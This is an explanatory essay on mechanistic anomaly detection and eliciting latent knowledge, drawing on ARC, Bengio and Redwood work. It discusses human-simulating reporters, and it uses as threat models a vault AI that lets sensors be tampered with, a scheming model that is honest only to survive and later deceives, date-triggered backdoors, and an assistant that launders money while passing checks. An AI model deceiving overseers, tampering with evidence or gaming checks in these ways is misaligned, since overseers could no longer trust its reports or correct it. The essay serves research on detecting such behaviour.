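# Mechanistic anomaly detection and shared mechanisms as evidence for answers that cannot be checked

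## Checked and unchecked answers, and why a model gave them

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a family of proposed methods for noticing when an AI model has produced an output through an unusual internal process. The methods matter most when an answer looks reasonable but nobody can check it, so people can only examine how the model produced it. If the model produced it in the same way as thousands of answers that people checked and found correct, that seems like a reason to believe it. Whether it is a good reason, and whether anyone can tell that two answers were produced in the same way, are separate open problems.

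*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about temperature against the same reports, but they cannot check whether it is right that the sun was shining, because no instrument recorded sunshine. The model may still have a good guess, since sunshine affects the readings it receives. An answer is checked if somebody has verified its correctness independently of the model, as with the temperature, and unchecked if nobody has, as with the sunshine, where perhaps nobody can.

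Whether an answer can be checked depends on the instruments and skill available. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the inference remained unchecked until Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846. Access to the data is not always enough. A drone's operator may receive the same raw laser-scanner measurements as the drone's AI but be unable to interpret them.

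Suppose the weather model has answered a thousand temperature questions, all correctly. This record is weaker evidence about its sunshine answers than it seems. Copying a number from a report is a different task from inferring something the report omits, so the skill may not carry over. A second problem would remain however skilled the model was. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from examples labelled by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude about it. These predictions agree on every training example, but they differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, which is exactly the kind of code we would want the model to judge.

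### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of this difficulty is a story about a burglary in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. An AI system operates the parts in sequences too complicated for its owners to follow. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the vault camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the system carries them out. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would judge to be good.

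Some sequences of actions keep the thief out, while others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the recording still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video is the same in each case, and it is correct. Comparing predictions with recordings, the obvious way to check a predictor, therefore cannot show whether the diamond was stolen.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but insufficient, because a capable enough system may find a plan that defeats every camera, and because they would rather not have a system that is always searching for such plans. They hope to use the predictor itself. To predict correctly what a doctored camera will show, the predictor must somewhere have taken the doctoring into account, so it already contains the information and the problem is to extract it.

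The natural way to get this information from the predictor is to ask for it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train the reporter by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers score well on easy scenarios, in which the break-ins are clumsy and any human observer can see what happened. They then ask it about the hard scenarios.

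Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", translates the predictor's own representation of events into human terms. A human-simulating reporter, their "human simulator", works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. In the easy scenarios people see what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. In the case of the perfect fake, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human-simulating reporter answers that it is still there.

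Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives whatever is most probable according to the model's internal picture of the world, and truthful if it matches the actual world. An honest reporter can therefore be wrong if the predictor it reports on is badly informed. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once a model is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, but a user with an unchecked answer may not know whether the model has reached that point.

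Better training examples help only to a limited extent. The developers could have one person stage a break-in that fools other people and then supply the correct labels. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the most thorough observer possible, who considers every trick a human could have thought of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because a human-simulating reporter reproduces them and scores higher as a result.

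Friedl and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the evaluators, whether people or programs, make no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training procedure has no preference among models that perform equally well on the training cases. Then the procedure may produce a model that simulates its evaluators. If the evaluators do err in training, in a way that the model can learn, a fully capable model is certain to be a simulator. The result for error-free marking doesn't estimate how often a simulator would emerge. It also covers only procedures that choose models by performance, so it doesn't rule out a method that uses additional information about how a model computes its answers.

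### What there is to examine

A neural network, the kind of program this report discusses, is a long calculation done in stages called layers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are numbers that it computes afresh for each input. Each layer combines activations from earlier layers according to its weights and passes on the result. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern in the activations tracks, such as the presence of a wing in a photograph. A circuit is a part of the network that is enough, by some test, to reproduce the network's behaviour on a particular task. A probe is a simple classifier, usually just a weighted sum with a cut-off, that researchers train to read a property off the activations. The usual example, which appears in the research notes *MAD Agenda*, is a probe that learns from examples of a model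 lying and telling the truth, then sorts new statements into the same two classes.

The vault's predictor has the same weights whether the diamond is safe or stolen. Only the activations differ, and with them the parts of the network that produce the output. These are different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the internal computation that produced a given output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses an example from arithmetic. Fermat's test for prime numbers takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, raises a to the power n and divides by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, but so do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because of a series of coincidences among its factors, and the test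 result alone does not show which happened.

It is less clear when two outputs of a neural network come from the same mechanism. Every output comes from the same multiplications and additions if the description is coarse enough, and no two outputs share exactly the same mechanism if it is fine enough. The right level of description is somewhere in between, where "the diamond is there" and "the camera feed is false" count as different mechanisms but two ordinary quiet nights count as the same. Erik Jenner and collaborators say in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem.

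### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Anomaly detection is much older than these worries. Mark Xu explained the ordinary kind to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, using the example of a widget factory. Nobody at the factory can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures each widget and holds back any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The method is useful because it needs no description of the fault.

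Applied directly to an AI model, the method would measure the model's inputs or outputs. That achieves little in the vault example, because the thief aims to make the video measure as normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the factory's logic to the model's processing instead, comparing how the model handles an input with how it handled past inputs.

A model can handle an unusual input in its usual way. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add. If it receives two numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them by its usual method, a mechanistic detector should not flag them. A model may also handle an innocuous input in a way it has never handled any other. The distinction between unusual inputs and unusual handling matters in practice because a model in daily use constantly receives inputs somewhat unlike its training examples, and a detector that flagged all of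 them would be useless.

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) post on the AI Alignment Forum dated 25 November 2022 that describes joint work with Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the vault. The proposal starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and treats that as the normal reason for its appearance. The task is then to check whether the normal reason also accounts for a new prediction of a diamond on camera. This requires some workable notion of a reason, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate one. It does not require anyone to list the ways of tampering with a camera or to train a reporter that answers honestly.

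### Trusted examples, planted faults and scores

Every detector of this kind needs a standard of normality. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, call it the trusted set, meaning examples on which the model is known to behave normally. Both the answers and the way the model reached them must be normal, which is a stronger condition than correctness. For example, a human-simulating reporter answers every easy question about the vault correctly. If the trusted set were made up of its answers, the detector would treat simulating humans as the normal mechanism and would not flag the reporter for doing the same in a hard case.

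To test a detector, researchers need cases where they already know the mechanism is abnormal. They mostly create these by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. In an example from Keenan and colleagues, an image classifier labels one picture "airplane" because it contains an airplane, and another because somebody has added a small checkerboard pattern. The researchers know which mechanism produced each label. They use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively naturally, so it is still only a hope that results on planted faults will carry over to natural ones.

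A detector gives each case a suspicion score, and its user picks a threshold above which it raises an alarm. An alarm is false if nothing is wrong with the case. Xu mentioned a model that had seen only dates before 2023 in training and went into use in 2024. A detector that flags any new value of an internal quantity would raise false alarms on this model just because the dates were new. Lowering the threshold catches more real anomalies but also produces more false alarms, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

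Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Suppose a detector gives three normal cases scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalous cases scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one anomalous and one normal case, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0. With a threshold of 0.4, this detector catches both anomalies but raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.7, it raises no false alarms but misses one anomaly.

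A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. If one output in ten thousand is anomalous and the AUROC is 0.99, about a hundred normal outputs score higher than the anomalous one, and anyone checking outputs from the highest score down will examine those first.

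## The argument from a shared mechanism to a trustworthy answer

Suppose a model has judged a thousand short programs to be correct or faulty, and engineers have confirmed every verdict. It now judges a program that no engineer can follow. Somebody who wants to rely on the new verdict could argue that the same mechanism produced it as produced the others. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

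1. The model reached its checked answers for sound reasons.
2. There is a way of dividing the model's computation into mechanisms that makes "the same mechanism" a useful notion.
3. A test can show that the new answer came from the mechanism behind the checked ones.
4. That mechanism is as reliable on the new question as it was on the checked ones.

If all four premises hold, the new verdict is about as likely to be right as the old ones were. If any premise fails, the thousand confirmed verdicts give no reason to trust the new one, though it may still be right. A detector can establish premise 3 at most. Anyone who fits a detector to a trusted set has already assumed premise 1, and knowing how a model computed an answer does not show whether that method works on the new question.

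### Right answers and sound reasons

Engineers who confirm that a verdict is correct have not tested what produced it. The human-simulating reporter in the vault example is an extreme case of this problem.

Christiano and colleagues describe the two reporters by imagining that the predictor and a human observer each represent the world as a Bayes net, a set of linked facts with probabilities attached. The human's net has one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net has an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. The honest reporter searches these points for the diamond, then picks the human's value that matches where it is. The human-simulating reporter ignores the points and fills in the human's entry using only the video and the sequence of actions.

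It does this for every question, easy or hard, so a detector fitted to its easy answers has nothing to flag. A scheming model that always acts for the same strategic reason raises the same difficulty. More checked answers do not help either. The record of correct answers is equally probable under both reporters, so someone who starts with even odds between them still has even odds after a million correct answers.

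The argument fails either way, but whether premise 1 or premise 4 is at fault depends on what counts as a sound reason. On one reading, inferring what a person would conclude from the video is a sound way to find out what happened, as long as the video is good enough. Premise 1 then holds, and premise 4 fails when the video is not good enough. A stricter reader will insist that the reporter should have answered "yes" because the diamond was there, and will reject premise 1.

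The Alignment Research Center assumes that people have prepared the trusted set carefully enough that bad reasons, such as tampering or a fake diamond, together account for at most a small share ε of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. This is weaker and more realistic than assuming that the set contains no such cases, but it is still an assumption about how people assembled the examples, and nobody can confirm it by comparing predicted videos with recorded ones.

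### How finely to divide a computation

The argument closely resembles process reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Critics have long asked which process counts as the one that produced a given belief. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house.

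The particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, and it makes little sense to call a single occurrence reliable, because only a kind of process can have a track record. But the same events belong to many kinds. They are a case of forming a belief by sight, and of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. They are also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually an unreliable way to identify trees, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. The kinds are endless and their reliability varies widely, so reliabilists need to explain which kind matters.

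A neural network's answer also belongs to many kinds, and its track record depends on how finely we divide answers by the mechanism that produced them. If we divide them as finely as possible, every answer is the first of its kind and has no track record. At the coarsest level, all answers, including mistakes, share one mechanism, so the track record is just the model's overall score on checked questions, which people already had before they examined the model's internals.

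Between these extremes, a coarser description of the mechanism makes it easier to show that a new answer came from the usual mechanism, but gives weaker grounds for thinking that the mechanism will get this answer right. The argument needs a single level of detail at which both steps succeed. If a new answer is shown to share an origin with earlier ones only under a coarse description, evidence that a much more narrowly described mechanism is reliable doesn't justify trusting it.

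The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which reasons are divided too finely. Suppose that the tolerance ε for bad reasons is one in a billion, and that a model has a billion equally common ways of predicting that objects stay where they are. Each way then accounts for a billionth of the cases, the same share that the test must allow for tampering. If a new prediction depends on only one of these ways, the test cannot distinguish it from tampering, and a cautious test flags it. The proposed remedies are to make ε smaller, or to have the AI choose plans that draw on the ordinary reasons in roughly their usual proportions.

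Good answers of a new kind are harder to handle. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted examples contain no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as unfamiliar as the tampering, and a detector may flag both as equally anomalous. The owners would like the successful defence to be grouped with the cases where nobody attempted a theft, because the diamond is safe in both, but nothing guarantees that the network's computation separates the cases in the same way.

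Defining the usual mechanism as whatever makes the diamond look safe when it is safe makes premise 4 true by stipulation. But testing for that mechanism would require finding out whether the diamond is safe, which nobody can do. Conee and Feldman anticipated this sort of definition. They require a rule for choosing kinds of process to be principled, to classify beliefs defensibly, and not to presuppose the verdict it is meant to explain. A theory that recognised only two kinds, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would get plausible results, but only because somebody had already judged the evidence.

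Picking the kind case by case is no better. Conee and Feldman compare it to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins a race, then deciding what was suitable once the winner is known. The Alignment Research Center has the same worry about its own proposal. If one could sort individual cases into good and bad at will, one could always find an acceptable reason that covers any given case. The Center therefore wants to build a candidate for the usual reason by choosing terms from a sum.

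Conee and Feldman looked for a rule in common sense, in science and in context, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak". They found no rule in science because it sorts the same process into too many kinds. One act of seeing is an electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual process, and each of these is a legitimate scientific category. Features and circuits similarly let us describe a network in too many legitimate ways.

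Still, an engineer needs only a grain that suits one model and one sort of question, not a general theory of justification. The engineer can try several grains and see which best separates right answers from wrong ones in a held-out set of checked cases. Projects like those in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proceed without a principled definition of reasons, and their choice of measurements implicitly fixes the grain. This approach is sensible, but it can only be as informative as the checked cases, so it would not expose the human-simulating reporter, which makes no mistakes on those cases.

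### Alarms and certificates

Once somebody has chosen a grain, they still have to decide whether the test for the usual mechanism should serve as an alarm or a certificate. An alarm is useful if it goes off more often for anomalous answers than for normal ones. A certificate has to establish that no other mechanism produced the answer, including mechanisms nobody has thought of, so a detector that works well as an alarm can still be useless as a certificate.

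Suppose that of 1,000 unchecked answers, 980 come from the usual mechanism and are right, and 20 come from a second mechanism and are wrong. A test that rejects 5% of the first group and 80% of the second would reject 49 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Of the 935 answers it accepts, 4 would be wrong, or 0.43%, compared with 2% before the test. About three-quarters of the rejected answers would be right, which may be acceptable.

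Now suppose that the test does not respond to the second mechanism, so it rejects that mechanism's answers only 5% of the time, the same rate as for normal answers. It catches 1 of the 20 bad answers and accepts 950 answers in total, of which 19 are bad. The user has discarded 49 good answers, and the share of bad answers among those accepted is 2%, the same as before the test.

In general, if the test rejects a share d of bad answers and a share f of normal answers, then its acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by (1 − d)/(1 − f). In the first case this factor is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which turns odds of 20 to 980 into odds of 4 to 931. In the second case d equals f, so the factor is 1 and acceptance is no evidence about whether the answer is bad.

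Developers can estimate f by running the test on trusted examples that they did not use to build it. To estimate d, they need examples of the second mechanism, which they have only for mechanisms they have planted or already discovered. If they measure a detection rate of 80% on planted backdoors and use it to certify an answer, they are assuming that any unknown mechanism would be about as easy to detect as those backdoors.

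Finding the usual mechanism at work is not enough to show that an answer is trustworthy, because another mechanism may also have contributed to it. A language model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may answer "yes" because it represents the first as true, or because it represents the second as true. Finding the first belief in the activations does not show that the second played no part. A network may also contain several circuits that are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

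Some mechanisms could also be distinct even though no practical test can separate them. The composite number 561 passes Fermat's test by a coincidence: subtracting one from each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime p meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is p, and p − 1 divides itself. The test carries out the same arithmetic in both cases.

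Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians found them long after Fermat's test, and there is no obvious way to derive a better test automatically from Fermat's. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, the Alignment Research Center could not offer a clear example of two distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. It still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

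### Whether reliability carries over

The fourth premise can fail even if the first three hold. Suppose a routine adds numbers column by column, carrying as needed, but has room for only eight digits in the result. It correctly adds a thousand pairs of six-digit numbers, using a sound method. Given 60,000,000 + 70,000,000, it follows the same steps but has no room for the leading 1, so it returns 30,000,000. A detector that followed Xu's advice not to flag large numbers added by the usual method would accept this wrong answer.

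If we distinguish mechanisms finely enough, running out of room is a mechanism of its own. But the first eight-digit result would then also have counted as new, and the routine would have got it right.

Premise 4 requires that whatever the mechanism depended on in the checked cases still holds in the new one, not that the mechanism works everywhere. The addition routine depended on having enough room, which anyone can check by counting digits. The human-simulating reporter depended on a person being able to tell from the video what had happened. For a new video, checking whether a person could tell is about as hard as finding out what happened.

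*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method meant to get past the limits of any particular judge. The method trains a language model under a range of oversight standards, with the standard included in the input, so that users can later ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model already has the relevant knowledge. But nobody can supply training labels from an ideal evaluator, so the step from the best available oversight to ideal oversight still depends on premise 4.

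The way someone selects the question can also lower reliability. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number in that range that passes Fermat's test for every choice of a is prime about 99.95% of the time. But if someone searches for numbers above 100 that pass the test and whose digits add up to a multiple of three, every result will be a Carmichael number, beginning with 561, because all such numbers are divisible by three and so cannot be prime.

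The Alignment Research Center uses the Fermat test to describe the general case. If people use the test to look for a large prime with some further property, and that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they may well find a number that passes the test but isn't prime. The vault's system similarly searches for plans whose predicted videos look good. A record from ordinary nights may therefore be very poor evidence about a plan selected because its video looks good, even if it is excellent evidence about the next ordinary night.

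### A predictor for observed and latent questions

The way developers train a model might support premise 4, even if nobody inspects how the model reached a particular answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a case of this kind for a proposed system called the Scientist AI Predictor, which takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the design, gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05. The Predictor has to answer questions about things that people have observed and also about latent matters, such as a person's intentions, whose truth no record in its data states directly.

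The training data distinguish facts from claims. They include as a fact that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they record the idea that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards only as something the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025. Whether that statement is true becomes a latent question. The designers want a user to be able to ask what is true and get an answer other than a prediction of what people would say, as the honest reporter would give in the vault example.

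The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad distribution over possible causal models of the world and updating it on all the data. In symbols, the Predictor's output Q(y | x) for a statement y in a context x should approach Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), where P₀ is the initial distribution and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective, a score that training reduces, to be zero if Q agrees with Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

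Bengio and colleagues' main result concerns observable statements, which somebody might observe directly or deduce from such observations. Where the observed data settle whether an observable statement is true, the Predictor can be made to sort statements into true, false and unknown much as the ideal posterior would, approaching it more closely with more data and computation. The proof relies on the fact that only the posterior scores zero on the training objective, so enough training brings the Predictor close to it, and the posterior itself stabilises as informative data accumulate. They point out that most statements fall outside this result, because the data leave some uncertainty about them.

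For uncertain statements, they ask about the posterior probability instead of whether the statement is true. We may never learn whether a certain person intends to deceive, but the initial distribution and the data determine whether the posterior probability of deceit is between 0.90 and 0.95. If the Predictor's output is within 0.01 of the posterior, an output of 0.93 means the posterior is between 0.92 and 0.94, which is inside that range. The user gets an accurate reading of the evidence, though the evidence can still be misleading.

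Extending the claim to latent statements requires further assumptions. The Predictor must converge to the posterior on the questions that people ask. The causal models that best explain the data must typically include facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. Bengio and colleagues find this plausible because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people have written about it. A statement in factual form must also keep its intended meaning in areas where nobody has observed whether it is true. To encourage this, whenever somebody asserts a claim, the system must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the assertion.

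They also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This is worded much like premise 4, but the mechanisms here are regularities in the world, such as physical laws. Two events can share such a mechanism without the network using the same computation for both.

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption about meaning. A Predictor could come to treat "X is true" as if it meant "a careful observer would assert X", which would make it a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues argue that this misreading would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences of the same statement, and would give a less compact account of the data. Christiano and colleagues had considered similar consistency checks and were more pessimistic. They suspected that a bad reporter could always find some way to look consistent, since otherwise the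 checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. With a sufficiently complicated predictor, looking consistent might even take less computation than honest translation. They also described their argument as very far from watertight, and the question remains open.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked which part of the programme was likely to be hard. Bengio (2025) answered that latent variables might drift in meaning, could not completely rule this out, and suggested testing whether the Predictor understands statements as an ordinary language model does. The later paper adds tests with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what somebody claimed.

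The accuracy argument therefore rests on the training objective. An objective that scored every latent question against the posterior would penalise a human simulator wherever it departed from the posterior. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues would also not apply, because it covers training procedures with no preference among models that do equally well on the training cases. Bengio and colleagues state the objective as a requirement for a future design and do not report a trained system that meets it. They describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic, meaning that the claims hold as data and computation grow without limit, and they describe their arguments for several assumptions as informal.

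The argument is made without examining the Predictor's activations or showing that it computes latent answers the same way it computes observable ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor's hidden layers might contain deductions that never appear in its answers, and that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved. In the talk, Bengio presented this as tolerable because, with enough data and computation, people can trust the Predictor's confident answers even if it fails to report some of what it could deduce. With finite training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues compare these errors to the failures of well-established scientific theories when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

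## Testing whether the usual explanation still applies

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own proposal does examine the network. The plan is to explain, from the weights, why a model behaves as it does on the trusted set, and then check whether the same explanation covers a new answer. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* splits the work into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a given explanation. Finding the explanations is the main technical risk, but we can describe the rest of the plan by assuming they have been found.

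One explanation for the steady diamond in the vault predictor's output is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. This explains how the predictor got its weights, but the Alignment Research Center wants an explanation that takes the weights as given and derives the predictions from them. That explanation must account for why millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, why several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and why it hardly changes from one frame to the next. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic things that stay put. A more complex one might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, so that the steady picture follows from physics.

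Suppose that between two frames a robber swaps the diamond for a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture is still steady, but the explanation about atoms no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms has changed. The explanation would fail even if the fake were an exact atom-for-atom replica. The arrangement is normally stable because it withstands small disturbances, but here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to leave it as it was. If a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, the Center thinks one could plausibly define that action as not stealing it.

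### Estimates without proofs

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) works towards a standard weaker than proof. Nobody expects to prove, from the weights of a complex predictor, that a diamond present in one frame will probably be present in the next. A heuristic explanation uses ordinary deduction but fills gaps in our knowledge with default guesses, which later arguments may overturn. The main default is the presumption of independence. If we have estimates of the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying: P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For averages, the same rule is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

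Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both should be true about one time in 80, so we expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. Some of that error is luck, and some comes from a relation we ignored. A prime of this size is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

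An overlooked relation can also ruin an estimate. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers in which both are prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability attached to a heuristic estimate allows for luck but not for the discovery of an unnoticed relation.

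Researchers hope to build a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how it should behave using the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and so averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the arguments cover all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

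A small logic circuit is more like a neural network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider one with three random on-off inputs, whose output is on when exactly one of two intermediate values is on. If we treat everything in the circuit as independent, each intermediate value is on with probability 3/8, and the estimate for the output is (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is only 0.25, because the two intermediate values share an input and so tend to agree. A better argument would account for this.

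These estimates are much easier to obtain than proofs, because a proof has to rule out every further correlation or coincidence, while a heuristic argument only has to account for those already found. For a large network, a short proof of an interesting property may not exist. The estimates should still be consistent with any proof the estimator is given. For example, if it is given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should never be negative.

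Running the network many times would be easier still, but it would show only how often the diamond appears, and the Center wants to know why it appears. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events, since it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell an event of probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of probability 2⁻⁵¹². Analysing a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish the two quickly.

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead can usually do so by choosing which arguments to present. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

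Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses a different notion of explanation, in which a hypothesis about a network specifies which activations can be replaced without affecting the network's behaviour. Researchers test the hypothesis by replacing those activations with ones from other inputs and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, someone who thinks that only the predictor's record of the diamond's position affects the picture could replace all the other activations with ones from other nights and check whether the picture changes. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. Causal scrubbing measures behaviour by running an altered network, whereas a heuristic argument tries to derive the behaviour from the weights. The Alignment Research Center thinks either could serve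 in its plan and expects them to run into similar difficulties.

### From an explanation to an alarm

Suppose a circuit takes three whole numbers a, b and c, and accepts them if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. It accepts 3, 8, 5 because b is the largest. It also accepts 9, 4, 9, but only because a and c happen to be equal. With random numbers from a wide range, b is the largest about a third of the time, and a and c are almost never equal. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses this example to show what a good estimator could do. An estimator given only the proof that the circuit accepts whenever b is at least as large as a and c should return 1 for 3, 8, 5 and something close to 0 for 9, 4, 9. The circuit accepted both, so the low estimate shows that it accepted the second for some other reason.

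Christiano, Hilton and colleagues extend this to a neural network M that has learned to do well on a set of inputs D. A loss function L(x, M(x)) scores its output on an input x, with lower scores being better. The method looks for a set of arguments Π that makes the estimator G expect good performance, so that

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π)

is low. With no arguments at all, the estimator should treat M as a network with random weights, which would perform badly. Arguments that bring the estimate down must therefore contain some information about how M's weights produce good results.

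When M then scores well on a new input x*, the method computes G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π). The user already knows the score, but a low estimate indicates that the reasons for M's success on D also predict a good score on x*. If the estimate is high, M did well for some other reason, and the method flags x*.

The difference matters when somebody can cheat the scoring. Neyman imagines a financial assistant that earns a high score if it makes a profit and its actions pass a legal check. On the trusted inputs, it profits from good trades. Later, it launders money and covers its tracks well enough to pass the check. Its score is just as high, but arguments about good trades give no reason to expect a high score in this case.

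An explanation may also fail because one of its steps has become false. In his interview with Filan, Xu discussed a model that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50. Suppose its developers trained it only up to day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the step that the date has always been before day 50 when the model checked. On day 50 that step becomes false, so a detector can raise an alarm even though nobody knows what the model will do next.

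The Center hopes that a similar difference would expose a model that predicts accurately only to survive. On the trusted set, such a model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once it begins to deceive, its answers also vary for strategic reasons. This works only if the explanation treats the decision to be honest as a fixed fact, like the date check. An explanation that derived the honesty from the model's wish to survive would also explain the deception.

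All of this requires an estimator whose errors are not systematic. If G routinely overestimated the loss on some harmless kind of input, it would raise alarms about those inputs however M had processed them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues spend most of their paper on the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They borrow from the law of iterated expectations, a rule in probability theory by which my best guess today about what my best guess will be tomorrow must equal my best guess today. For an estimator, the rule becomes

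G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π. In the example of the twenty digits, the estimator's guess about its next estimate should be 90 before it has received the first digit. If it could already tell that the next estimate would be 90.5, it should have moved there at once.

An estimator could satisfy this equation trivially by treating any question about its own output as a special case. The researchers therefore tried requiring that its errors average to zero over a range of problems. This was difficult even for simple quantities. In one natural problem, about the product of several related random variables, they showed that combining two estimates linearly so that the errors average to zero is #P-hard, and such problems are believed to be intractable. The range of problems also seemed arbitrary. They did not find a formal property that satisfied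 them, so the method for detecting anomalies relies on an estimator that nobody has yet been able to specify.

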